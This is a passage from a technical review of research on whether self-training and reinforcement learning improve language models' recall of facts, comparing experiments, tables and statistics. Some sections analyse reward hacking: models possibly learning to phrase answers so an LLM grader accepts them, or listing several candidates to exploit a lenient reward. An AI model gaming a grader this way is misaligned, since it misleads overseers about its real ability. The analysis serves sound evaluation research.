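$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(r,a\mid x)\;\big|\;a\ \text{correct}\big]=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{r,\;a\ \text{correct}}\nabla p_\theta(r,a\mid x)=\frac{\nabla t}{t}.$$

If the model always gets a question right, $t$ is at its maximum, so $\nabla t$ is zero. Training on rationales for such a question has no effect on average, because they are typical samples of what the model already does. The useful questions are those the model sometimes gets wrong. But questions it nearly always gets wrong rarely appear among the 40,000 kept outputs. Those questions include the ones about facts the model holds but rarely recalls, which training is supposed to bring out.

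Strictly, this calculation holds only for the first training step, before the model moves away from its old samples. The version that Ma and Hewitt tested had gone through its 40,000 samples almost five times, and by then it may have been learning the samples' wording more than anything about recall.

Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the score on Natural Questions by 1.3 points, more than static RFT did. On TriviaQA, the dataset used for training, static RFT gained 3.7 points and the prompt gained 1.1. The prompt also raised the RL-trained model's score on Natural Questions from 34.9% to 36.5%, so even RL had not trained the model to write the best rationales it could.

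*Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*, a short summary of the work from Columbia University, treats the gap between the two trained models as confirmation that on-policy adaptation drives the improvement. The comparison doesn't establish this, because RL differed from static RFT in other ways that could have contributed. RL also lowered the probability of wrong answers, which static RFT doesn't do directly, doubled the reward for exact matches, and used about 317,000 sampled answers, compared with 40,000 for RFT.

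### A baseline without rationales

Ma and Hewitt also trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA's correct answers alone, replacing each rationale with a stock phrase such as "Answer:" and the correct answer. In the three configurations they tried, the model recalled only 25–26% of the TriviaQA test answers, down from 60.1% before this training.

Losing the rationale accounts for 15 points of the 34-point drop, since the untrained model scored 45.2% when Ma and Hewitt forced it to skip its rationale. The training itself must have caused the other 19 points.

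A loss this large looks more like the result of a broken baseline than evidence that a model has to train on its own rationales, so the baseline is a poor measure of what the rationales contributed. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on bare TriviaQA answers, the models' scores moved by less than three points, and GPT-J gained a great deal from bare answers on CommonsenseQA. Perhaps putting a fixed phrase where gpt-oss-20b normally reasons disrupted it in a way that has little to do with facts. Two of the configurations also used a learning rate five times as high as RL's, although the third used the same rate as RL and did worst.

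### Do the rationales get better?

Training apparently doesn't improve the model's reasoning in any way a reader would notice. Ma and Hewitt found no consistent improvement in the reasoning after RL. In many cases where only the trained model was right, it just stated the answer earlier.

One question was which writer's first works were collected as *Plain Tales from the Hills*. The untrained model proposed Rabindranath Tagore, then switched to an "Abdul Hamid", which it gave as its answer after some back and forth. The trained model's entire rationale was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." It went from the question to the name in one step, and *On the Tip of the Tongue* attributes many closed-book errors to that step. If this case is typical, RL mainly improved direct recall rather than the reasoning in the rationales.

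Another question asks which country's largest hydroelectric plant is the Manuel M. Torres Dam. The untrained model answered South Africa. The trained model first suggested Mexico, then Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia, before returning to Mexico and giving the dam's fuller name, its river and its state. This could be factual priming or a lucky guess.

Although the answer often comes earlier, the rationales got longer. On TriviaQA their average length rose from 94 to 107 tokens. This understates the change, because rationales that end in a correct answer are much shorter than the others and became more common after training. Rationales with correct answers grew from 41 to 55 tokens on average, and those with wrong answers from 174 to 227, an increase of about a third in each group. The filler experiments showed that extra length can help by itself, but it doesn't explain RL's lead over static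 RFT. Static RFT's rationales were nearly as long, at 104 tokens on average, and it gained far less.

Training on trivia also raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 80.9% to 83.9%. Recalling trivia doesn't help with algebra, so RL must have taught the model something more general, such as settling on an answer sooner or following the instructions more closely. But when the prompt included "think step-by-step", the model scored 80.4% both before and after training. This more general learning may also account for some of the 4.2-point gain on Natural Questions.

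Both methods checked only the answer, not the quality of the rationale, so it isn't surprising that the rationales look no better. Gekhman and colleagues call it "non-trivial" to train a model to prefer rationales that state true facts.

In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the form of the rationale more closely. Their models write search queries and then write the search results from memory, and the RL reward depends partly on keeping to this format. The trained models did better than earlier ones trained with a real search engine or a model standing in for one. This shows that a model can use its own memory as a substitute for search during RL. The implications for recall are less clear, because most of the benchmarks use questions that each require several facts.

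Fan and colleagues also measured how much room such training has to improve recall. Given 1,024 tries per question, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced the right TriviaQA answer at least once for 81.2% of questions, and a 70-billion-parameter version did so for 81.4%. The larger model presumably stores many more facts, so the near tie suggests that, with this many tries, some of the correct answers are guesses. The smaller model therefore probably has less room to improve than its score suggests.

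### From rare facts to common ones

Zhang and colleagues designed their experiment so that nothing learned about the training facts could answer the test questions:

1. They took 5,000 questions from PopQA and counted how often each question's subject and answer appear within 100 tokens of each other in Dolma, a large public collection of training text.
2. Pairs that never appear together became candidates for training. Pairs that appear together more than 100 times became candidates for testing.
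3. They asked Qwen3-8B each question three times and kept only the questions it got wrong every time.
4. They separated the two sets by relation. If a training question asks for a composer, for example, no test question does.

This left 731 training questions about rare facts and 208 test questions about common ones. The untrained model scores 0% on both by construction. If it scores higher on the test questions after training, it either held the answers already or has become better at guessing, since it didn't learn them from the training set.

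The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 208. The intervals here use the Wilson formula, which Zhang and colleagues also apply:

| Training method | Where the training text comes from | Test questions correct | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Answer key | 2 | 0.96% | 0.3–3.4% |
| Static RFT | Starting model | 5 | 2.40% | 1.0–5.5% |
| Iterated RFT | Current model | 20 | 9.62% | 6.3–14.4% |
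| GRPO | Current model | 21 | 10.1% | 6.7–14.9% |

Static RFT trains the model on its own correct outputs instead of the answer key's text. The model answered three more questions correctly than with SFT, which could easily be luck. Iterated RFT, which keeps sampling as the model changes, gained 15 more questions over static RFT. If those two methods were equally good, a difference that large would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand times. GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely, gained one more question over iterated RFT.

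Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from repeated on-policy exploration, and their results support this better than Ma and Hewitt's do. But the gain could also come from having more correct outputs to train on. The starting model had failed every training question three times, so it can't have given static RFT many correct outputs. Iterated RFT gets more of them, as well as fresher samples, because the model improves during training. Separating the two explanations would require sampling from the starting model until static RFT had as many correct outputs as iterated RFT.

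SFT may also have been at a disadvantage because the learning rate may not have suited it. Zhang and colleagues chose the rate based on how well RL did in short trial runs, then trained SFT in the same setup.

GRPO could be considerably better than iterated RFT despite their near tie, because with 208 questions the uncertainty in the difference is about six points either way. Yang and colleagues found iterated RFT well behind RL in larger tests, in which the models answered without rationales.

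It is also doubtful how much this experiment tests rationales. Zhang and colleagues used the instruct version of Qwen3-8B, which doesn't have a separate thinking stage. The reward checks only whether an accepted answer appears anywhere in the response, so a bare name gets the same reward as reasoning that ends in that name. The result therefore concerns training on a model's own correct outputs, whether or not they included rationales. Ma and Hewitt's model wrote a rationale every time, so theirs is the more direct test, though it has fewer controls.

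### How can a model learn from questions it fails?

RFT and GRPO both need at least one correct sample, but Zhang and colleagues chose training questions that the model had failed three times. Failing a question three times is only weak evidence that the model can't answer it. If the model answers a question correctly on 5% of tries, there is an 86% chance that it fails all three and the question enters the training set. If the trainer then samples eight answers, there is a 34% chance that at least one is correct.

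Training thus starts from a few rare successes, which make those answers more likely to appear in later samples. Yang and colleagues saw this even with answers that were much harder to elicit, some of which hadn't come up once in 128 samples before training.

Some of those first successes were probably lucky guesses. PopQA asks for things like a person's occupation or a song's genre, which one can often guess without having heard of either. For facts that never appear in Dolma, guesses may even earn most of the early rewards. The model would then be practising guessing, or inferring the answer from clues such as the sound of a name. The test questions use different relations, so a habit like answering "politician" whenever asked for an occupation couldn't help there, but a more general habit could, such as offering a name where the model used to answer "I don't know".

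### Was the starting score really zero?

The untrained model scored 0% because Zhang and colleagues removed every question it got right in any of three runs. On a fourth run, it would almost certainly have answered a few of the remaining questions correctly. If the model gets a question right one time in five, it has a 51% chance of missing it three times in a row. If a tenth of the 208 questions were like that, it would get about four of them right on the next run, or 2% of the total.

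The SFT and static RFT models give a rough estimate of how many correct answers were recovered by chance. Both answered the same questions after training, with the same opportunity for lucky recoveries. SFT got two right and static RFT got five. Unless their training made recall worse, chance explains at most perhaps a quarter of the 20 or 21 correct answers. A fourth run of the untrained model would have been a cleaner control.

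The reward has a different loophole. Any response that contains an accepted answer is rewarded, so the model could learn to list several candidates. Ma and Hewitt's lenient score largely avoids this because it counts only one answer per reply. If Zhang and colleagues graded the test questions with the same check they used for the reward, a model that learned to name three composers instead of one would score higher without recalling any more facts. A model trained with SFT sees only single answers and wouldn't learn this habit, so the gap between SFT and the methods that sample would widen.

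A test set made up only of questions the model previously got wrong also can't show losses. If training helped the model recall 21 of those facts but made it forget 30 others it used to recall, the score would still rise from 0% to 10.1%. The gains on Natural Questions are measured on the whole test set, so they account for such losses.

### Are the test facts really in the weights?

The design relies on the test facts being common enough that they must have appeared in Qwen3-8B's training data. But Dolma isn't that training data, which Qwen3's developer, Alibaba, hasn't published.

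The mismatch does little harm for the test facts, because a pair of names that occurs together more than 100 times in one huge collection of web text very probably occurs together in another. It matters more for the training facts, because a pair that is absent from Dolma may be in Qwen3's training data. The model may therefore have already held some of the "unseen" facts, which would help explain how it produced any correct answers to learn from. This doesn't undermine the main result, which depends only on the training facts differing from the test facts.

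A bigger problem is that names can appear together often in text that doesn't state the fact. Zhang and colleagues' sample questions include "What genre is Holiday?" and "Who was the composer of America?" "Holiday" must appear near "pop" or "rock" thousands of times in text that has nothing to do with the song. Questions with such ambiguous subjects would tend to land in the common group, and the model would tend to fail them, which is the other condition for getting into the test set. Some of the 208 facts may therefore be much rarer than their counts suggest, or missing altogether.

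If the model does not hold many of these facts, the 10.1% understates the effect of training on the facts it does hold. Calderon and colleagues found that even a model with 27 billion parameters had not stored 23% of their Wikipedia facts, and Qwen3-8B is less than a third of that size. Running their context test on the 208 questions before training would have shown how many facts were available to recover.

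### What changes inside the model?

If RL improves retrieval without changing stored facts, we might expect a trained model to process questions differently but represent the facts in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested this in several versions of Qwen2.5-32B. They wrote 100 pairs, each with a question about a medical code and a statement that gives the answer. One statement describes a code as "extraction of right pelvic bone, open approach".

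They fed each text to the base model and to a version with further training, and recorded the hidden state at the last token in each layer. For layer $\ell$, they then averaged the cosine similarity of the two models' states over the $N=100$ texts:

$$s(\ell)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{h_i^{\text{base}}(\ell)\cdot h_i^{\text{trained}}(\ell)}{\lVert h_i^{\text{base}}(\ell)\rVert\;\lVert h_i^{\text{trained}}(\ell)\rVert}.$$

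A value of 1 means that the two states point in the same direction. The table gives the average over all 64 layers and the value in the least similar layer:

| Compared with the base model | Questions, average | Statements, average | Questions, lowest layer | Statements, lowest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct version | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.729 | 0.871 |
| RL-trained version (QwQ-32B) | 0.950 | 0.961 | 0.810 | 0.876 |
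| Distilled version | 0.808 | 0.892 | 0.634 | 0.778 |

Questions changed more than statements in every version. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that further training changes how a model handles a question but leaves its stored knowledge mostly intact.

The evidence for that is weak. The averages differ by only 0.011 in the RL-trained version. The instruct version has almost the same difference, and a larger one in its lowest layer, so the pattern isn't specific to RL and can't explain why RL does better.

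Another, simpler explanation is that training changed how replies begin, which would happen whether or not it affected memory. The model prepares its reply at the last token of a question, and the top layer there largely determines the first word. Similarity is in fact lowest in the top layer for both the instruct and the RL-trained versions. By the last token of a statement, the model has already read the answer. Two models can therefore represent "open approach" in much the same way even if neither could have said what the code meant, so the similarity of the statements is weak evidence about whether the fact is in the weights.

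### Training on another model's rationales

The distilled version in the table learned by SFT on rationales written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. It is a useful contrast with self-training because it had plenty of good rationales to imitate, but they weren't its own. Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-32B that answered without special prompting:

| Version | MedConceptsQA | PopQA |
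|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1% | 28.1% |
| Instruct | 37.9% | 30.2% |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| RL-trained | 48.2% | 38.6% |

The distilled model did better than the base and instruct versions on PopQA, so Zhang and colleagues are too harsh in calling distillation ineffective for knowledge retrieval. But the distilled model trailed the RL-trained version on both PopQA and MedConceptsQA. On MedConceptsQA, telling it to recall the structure of the medical codes first closed only part of the gap. It reached 44.7%, against 50.5% for the RL-trained model with the same prompt.

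They also read 40 of the distilled model's wrong answers to questions about medical codes. In 80% of them, the model imitated self-correction without correcting anything. Asked about code 00.09, for example, it wrote that the code stood for a kind of therapeutic ultrasound, added "Wait, but just to double-check", and then repeated the same answer. In the other 20%, it alternated between options and ended on a wrong one.

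This fits an intuitive explanation of why another model's rationales might not work. When DeepSeek-R1 writes that a category covers operations on the bladder, it is recalling a fact it holds. A smaller model that trains on that sentence learns to write something similar at the same point, whether or not it holds the fact. The advantage of the smaller model's own correct rationales is that it could produce every step from what its weights already contained, even if some steps were guesses.

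However, Zhang and colleagues examined only wrong answers, and only from the distilled model. The RL-trained model may write just as many empty double-checks in its wrong answers. The two models also came from different companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which used different questions and amounts of training. A test of whether it matters who wrote the rationales would train two copies of the same model on the same questions, one with its own correct rationales and one with another model's, and test both on held-out facts.

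## Do the gains need rationales, or only practice at answering?

A model can get much better at answering factual questions without writing any rationales. Yang and colleagues used RL to train three models to answer trivia questions in a few words, and the models' scores on held-out facts from three datasets rose by about 10 points on average. Better recall after training on rationales is therefore not evidence that the rationales caused it. How much of this gain is better recall is less certain, because the models also learned to give answers that the grader accepts.

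### Training without rationales

Yang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt asked for a single entity, as concisely as possible. The model sampled five answers to each question, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each one with the reference answer and scored it 1 or 0. GRPO used these scores as rewards. They trained each model separately on each dataset, for eight passes through the questions. The training sets were 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, 10,000 from Natural Questions, 5,000 from PopQA and 2,000 from SimpleQA.

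To keep the training facts out of the test, they found the ten training questions most similar to each test question. They used Qwen2.5-72B to judge whether any of the ten asked for the same fact, and removed the test question if so. This removed 8.6% of the Natural Questions test set and 4.5% of TriviaQA's.

They compared RL with three other methods. SFT trained on the reference answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained on pairs, favouring the reference answer over the wrong answer the model gave most often. Iterated RFT sampled new answers after each pass. All the figures are percentages of correct answers:

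| Model and test | Untrained | SFT | DPO | Iterated RFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 63.5 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 65.2 | 69.9 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 30.2 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 36.7 | 46.4 |
| Llama, PopQA | 23.5 | 29.5 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| Llama, SimpleQA | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| OLMo, TriviaQA | 54.9 | 57.7 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| OLMo, Natural Questions | 22.8 | 25.4 | 23.1 | 25.3 | 36.9 |
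| OLMo, PopQA | 21.1 | 25.7 | 21.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| OLMo, SimpleQA | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 49.4 | 51.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 | 59.9 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 21.4 | 23.7 | 22.9 | 27.0 | 34.1 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 17.0 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| Qwen, SimpleQA | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Yang and colleagues put RL's average relative gain at about 27%, which matches the average over all twelve rows. Without SimpleQA, the average would be 36%.

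Training on one dataset also raised scores on another in nearly every pair that didn't involve SimpleQA. Larger models gained as well. On Natural Questions, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 rose from 34.6% to 49.6%, the 14-billion version gained 17 points, and the 32-billion version gained 14. A different RL algorithm, PPO, gave almost the same results as GRPO.

None of the methods helped on SimpleQA, where the results changed by fewer than 20 questions out of about 2,200. Yang and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, since a model that almost never answers correctly gives RL little to reinforce. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on the other datasets, where rewards were plentiful, didn't help much on SimpleQA either. More likely, models of this size lack most of SimpleQA's facts.

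### Could prompting do the same?

Yang and colleagues also tried two ways of improving the untrained models' answers. First, they prompted the models to recall the relevant facts step by step before answering. This helped in some cases, but RL did better for all three models on all three of the easier datasets. Second, they used majority voting, which takes the most common of a model's 32 answers. This barely helped, and 64 votes were no better than 8. Voting can't select a correct answer that the model rarely gives.

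These results don't show that practice at answering is better than writing rationales, because the models were trained to answer but had no special training in writing rationales to recall facts. Skipping the rationale can lower the scores of models that normally write one. When Ma and Hewitt forced Olmo-3-7B-Think to skip its rationale, its score fell from 55.1% to 41.4% on TriviaQA and from 28.0% to 23.1% on Natural Questions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost less than a point on each. Some of Olmo's loss may come from having to answer in an unfamiliar way.

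Neither study makes the comparison needed to show what rationales add. Yang and colleagues used RL only to train models that answer directly, and Ma and Hewitt used it only to train models that write rationales. The gains of 13 to 16 points that Yang and colleagues report on Natural Questions cannot be compared directly with Ma and Hewitt's 4.2 points, because Yang and colleagues trained on Natural Questions itself, while Ma and Hewitt trained on TriviaQA. Ma and Hewitt's model also had less to gain from practice, since its rationales had already raised its score from 24.6% to 30.7% before any RL.

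### Learning a dataset's conventions

Learning how a dataset's answers usually look, such as whether to give a year or a full date, is probably not the main reason RL raises scores on Natural Questions. SFT trains the model on 10,000 reference answers in the dataset's own style, yet it changed scores there by only −0.7 to +2.6 points, compared with 13 to 16 for RL.

On PopQA, by contrast, SFT achieved about three quarters of RL's gain for Llama and OLMo, and nearly all of it for Qwen. Many PopQA questions share an answer, such as a common genre or occupation. The filter that removed overlapping facts was designed to keep test questions whose answer also appears in training, as long as they ask about a different subject. A model can therefore learn which answers are common and guess better without recalling anything. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using different relations for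 training and testing, so their result is better evidence of recall, though their test was much smaller.

The transfer between datasets shows that the models learned more than patterns specific to one answer key. But every dataset used the same prompt and grader, so a habit that raises the grader's scores would transfer too.

### Does the grader explain part of the gain?

Yang and colleagues checked their grader against people on 200 answers from Llama and Qwen to TriviaQA and Natural Questions, half from before RL and half from after. They also had five other models grade the same answers. Their published counts give the number of answers out of 100 that each grader accepted:

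| Grader | Before RL | After RL | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56 | 64 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (used in training) | 45 | 59 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 55 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 47 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51 | 60 | 9 |

No model accepted an answer that people rejected, and Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more often after RL (95%) than before (89%). Yang and colleagues take this as evidence against reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the grader instead of improving at the task. They argue that reward hacking would have lowered the grader's agreement with people.

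This rules out a model that learned to get wrong answers past the grader, but the model may still have learned to phrase right answers in a way the grader recognizes, which would raise both agreement and scores. Before RL, the grader rejected 11 of the 56 answers that people accepted, so the untrained models answered more questions correctly than their scores suggest. After RL, it rejected 5 of 64.

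We can estimate how much this matters. Over the same two models and two datasets, the average score on the full tests rose from 41.1% to 52.6%, a gain of 11.5 points. Dividing each score by the share of correct answers that the grader accepted at that stage gives a corrected gain:

$$\frac{52.6}{59/64}-\frac{41.1}{45/56}\;\approx\;57-51\;=\;6.$$

By this estimate, about half of the gain on these tests comes from answers that are easier to accept, and the other half from an increase in correct answers. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 16 rejected answers, and a difference this large between the two stages could be due to chance. A larger human check would take little work and would measure the effect much more precisely.

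Another result hints that the untrained scores are too low. After training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 34.1% on Natural Questions, almost the same as the untrained 72-billion version, and every size gained a similar amount. Training could have produced this pattern by fixing a problem that all the models shared, such as giving answers too vague for the grader. But a shared retrieval problem would produce the same pattern.

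Yang and colleagues also trained with an exact-match reward, which raised scores on Natural Questions by only 1.4 to 3.7 points. They attribute the small gain to sparse rewards, since many correct answers are worded differently from the reference and get no reward. GRPO also lowers the probability of those answers whenever another sample in the group matches the reference. Because the exact-match gain is so small, learning the reference wording can't account for most of RL's gain with the model-based grader.

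### Does the model also need to learn from wrong answers?

Yang and colleagues found that iterated RFT achieved only about 43% of RL's average gain on the three easier datasets. They concluded that a model needs a signal against wrong answers as well as training on correct ones. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods and attributed the gain to repeated sampling from the current model. The two groups therefore disagree about how much self-generated correct answers alone can improve recall.

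The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Yang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 2,000 to 10,000, including easy ones | 731, all of which the model had failed |
| Samples per question | 5 | 16 |
| When RFT samples again | After a full pass through the questions | For every batch |
| Correct answers RFT keeps | One per question | All |
| How training grades answers | Another model compares meanings | An accepted answer appears in the response |
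| Test questions | The whole test set | 208 that the model had failed |

Stale samples probably explain some of the gap between RFT and RL. In RFT, Yang and colleagues trained on thousands of answers before sampling new ones, while in RL they sampled new answers for each batch of 128 questions. The two methods differ in how current their samples are as well as in how they treat wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of newer samples within GRPO. Test accuracy was 10.1% with new samples for every update, 7.7% with new samples once per pass, and 3.4% with no new samples. The difference between 7.7% and 10.1% could be chance, but it is in the expected direction.

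The easy questions may also have limited RFT's gains. When all five answers to a question are correct, GRPO ignores the question, while RFT still trains on one of the answers, to little effect. Zhang and colleagues had removed the questions the model could already answer, so less of their RFT training was on easy questions.

Another possibility is that RFT damages some of what the model could already recall. On Natural Questions, Llama's accuracy under RFT peaked early and then fell sharply. Yang and colleagues tested on whole datasets, so newly wrong answers count against the method. Zhang and colleagues' test set can't show such losses.

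The loophole in Zhang and colleagues' reward, which lets a model name several candidates, may also have raised both scores and hidden a difference.

Finally, the near tie doesn't rule out a real difference. The 95% interval for GRPO's lead extends up to 4.8 points. If the lead were that large, RFT would achieve only about 60% of GRPO's gain, which isn't very far from 43%.

The claim that a model needs a signal against wrong answers is therefore unproven. If suppressing wrong answers were essential, it should help most on questions where the model prefers one, and Zhang and colleagues trained only on questions the model had failed. A fairer test would rerun RFT on Yang and colleagues' questions with new samples for every batch.

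### Practising on one set of facts to retrieve another

All of these experiments start with facts that a model may or may not hold. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, avoided that uncertainty by inventing 2,000 pairs of countries and capitals. They could then give two copies of a model different practice before teaching both of them the same new facts:

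1. **Practice.** One copy of Pythia-410M, a small open model with 410 million parameters, reads 1,000 of the facts as plain statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other copy reads the same facts in five forms, including "Capital of A: B." and a question with its answer.
2. **New facts.** Both copies read the other 1,000 facts as plain statements only. The text is identical for both, and each fact appears about eleven times.
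3. **Test.** Both copies complete prompts about 300 of the new facts, using the plain statement and seven other forms that appeared in neither stage.

The share of correct capitals, averaged over eight training runs, depended heavily on the form of the prompt:

| Prompt | Practised statements only | Practised five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
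| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |

Both copies hold the new facts, since both complete the plain statement almost every time. The gap in the second row must come from the practice, which ended before either copy had seen these facts. The first copy stayed at 0% even when trained four times as long on the plain statements.

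The "unseen" prompt is one of the practised forms with a dash in front, so the headline result is less impressive than it sounds. Accuracy stayed below 25% on "X capital:" and "X's capital is", which share no two consecutive tokens with any practised form. The practice carried over very well to new facts, but only when the wording was similar to a practised form.

In another version, the practice facts falsely paired each country with another country's capital. Average accuracy on the two colon prompts in the second and third rows still rose from 1.2% to 68.1%, compared with 94.4% after practice on currencies and 98.5% after practice on correct capitals. The gap between correct and false capitals doesn't cleanly measure the harm from false facts, because the false ones appeared in only one form.

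So training text can help a model retrieve facts it already holds even when the text supplies no useful facts itself. The same may be true of the lucky guesses that pass STaR's filter. A guess about one question can't teach the model the answer to another, but it does give the model practice at answering questions.

### The state just before the answer

Jang and colleagues traced the failures to the hidden state at the last token before the answer, which they call the *context state*. They ran the dash prompt on the copy that had practised only statements, and replaced its context state at an early layer with the one from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the plain statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. A random state of the same size didn't help, and neither did swapping the state at the country's name.

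The replacement state didn't need to come from the same fact. A state from a prompt about another country worked 95.1% of the time, and one from a prompt about currency worked 94.6% of the time, so the context state can't be supplying the capital. It seems to affect whether the model retrieves the answer, while information about which country the prompt names comes from elsewhere.

They then intervened during training instead of at the test. While the model read the new facts as plain statements, they shifted its context state towards the states that other prompt forms produce. After training, they removed the shift and tested the model normally. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after training without the shift and 10.0% after training with a random one. The model's internal state when it learns a fact therefore partly determines which prompts can later retrieve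 it.

This suggests that rationales could also help with recall by turning an awkward question into the beginning of a sentence the model has seen before. Ending the dash prompt with "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy from 0% to 94.8%, almost as much as replacing the hidden state, and a model that writes before it answers can make that change itself. Practice without rationales could teach the model to enter the right state directly, without needing the written sentence. Jang and colleagues didn't test rationales, but this would fit Huang and colleagues' result, in which models trained to stop writing their thoughts kept most or all of their gain.

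The same mechanism probably doesn't explain much of Yang and colleagues' gain. Jang and colleagues tested models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the invented facts they used appeared in only one sentence pattern, whereas real facts usually appear in many. The effect is also smaller in models with more relevant experience. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3% on the dash prompt after practising only statements. Yang and colleagues' models are several times larger and had already trained on many kinds of questions, so they probably didn't need basic practice with a question's form.

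### When rationales lower accuracy

Adding rationales to the training text can make a model worse. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets, once with answers alone and once with a rationale before each answer. The rationales lowered accuracy on 11 datasets. The seven gains were on four sets of mathematics problems, two sets of school science questions and apparently CREAK, a true-or-false test about well-known things. That would put CommonsenseQA among the losses, in contrast to STaR's results.

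The contrast may be due to who wrote the rationales. In this study, GPT-3.5 wrote them and the researchers kept those that led to the correct answer, so the method is distillation with STaR's filter, not self-training. Zhu and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with other student models and other rationale writers, and performance on some tasks still fell, but the student never wrote its own rationales. Most of the tasks also have little to do with recalling facts. They include judging whether a review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing.

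On the second of those tasks, rationales lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, or by 4.7 after a search for better training settings. To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales with meaningless tokens of about the same length on this task and two others, and accuracy returned to roughly the level of answer-only training. So the content of the rationales must have caused the drop, not the extra length or the delay before the answer.

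They also examined 100 questions that the answer-only model got right and the rationale-trained model got wrong. In 57 cases the rationale made no sense, in 18 it missed the point, and in 23 it only repeated the question. In one example, Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter because one of them wakes up late, and the model had to choose which one. It reasoned that this must be "the other person" and wrongly chose Hunter. An answer-only model can't make this kind of error because it doesn't write a rationale before answering.

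Rationales helped more on difficult tasks. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line relating the change in accuracy to the answer-only model's score. The printed equation has a plus sign where their plot requires a minus. With the sign corrected, the line predicts that rationales reduce accuracy when the answer-only model scores above about 84%. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, since a model that already scores 95% can gain at most five points but can lose many. The mathematics problems, where gains exceeded 40 points, also strongly influence the line. Using the line to predict results for factual recall would be unwise.

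*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) provides a result closer to recall, examining whether models can use facts they have just learned. Qwen3 did better on questions that required applying the new facts when it was trained on answers alone than when it was trained on a teacher's reasoning. The paper suggests that the student may learn its teacher's particular line of reasoning, whereas with answers alone it can organize the knowledge in its own way. Here too, the rationales came from another model.

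There is less evidence about harm from a model's own rationales. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, with no further training, to answer the test questions with and without a rationale, and its rationales also failed to help on some tasks. Training on such rationales could reinforce the bad ones that pass the filter. Training on the model's correct short answers avoids that risk but loses any benefit from good rationales.

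## Can training on self-generated text put new facts into a model?

STaR, RFT and RL can teach a model new facts because they compare its answers with an answer key that comes from outside the model. A model that doesn't know which county the town of Benedict is in can name the right one only by luck, but the comparison shows which guesses are right, and training on those can teach it the county. Without that check, training the model on its own text won't teach it the county.

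### How the answer key leaks into the training set

Suppose a model gets 100 questions with five options each. It holds the facts for 60 of them and answers those correctly, and it guesses at random on the other 40. About 8 of the guesses will be right, so a filter that keeps only rationales with correct answers will keep 68. Eight of those 68, or 12%, support a fact that the model lacked. The model wrote the rationales for all 40 guesses itself, but only the answer key could be used to separate the 8 with correct answers from the 32 with wrong ones.

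Rationalization can then add the other 32 facts, because the prompt shows the model the right option, but the hint often fails to produce a usable rationale. At the end of STaR's training on CommonsenseQA, Zelikman and colleagues got usable rationales from hints for 8.5% of the training questions, about two fifths of those the model had answered incorrectly. At that rate, hints would add 12 or 13 of the 32 facts.

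When a question has few possible answers, repeated sampling leaks almost as much as a hint. This table shows how many of the 40 missing facts would get through the filter:

| Kind of question | One guess per question | Eight guesses per question |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 20 | nearly all 40 |
| Five options | 8 | 33 |
| Open, with 1,000 equally plausible answers | 0.04 | 0.3 |

The filter therefore leaks a lot on CommonsenseQA and very little on open trivia questions. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions produce many poor rationales because guesses are often right, and they leave open how to filter them out. Rationalization doesn't depend on lucky guesses, so it can leak as much on open questions as on multiple-choice ones.

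### Why the leak can't explain gains on held-out facts

Learning that Benedict is in Hubbard County doesn't help a model say who founded a record label. To put this more exactly, let $A$ be the answer to a held-out question, $\theta$ the weights before training, $\theta'$ the weights afterwards, and $K$ the answer key for the training questions. Training computes $\theta'$ from $\theta$, $K$, the questions and some random sampling. If $K$ adds nothing about $A$ to what $\theta$ already contains, then

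$$I(A;\theta')\;\le\; I(A;\theta,K)\;=\;I(A;\theta).$$

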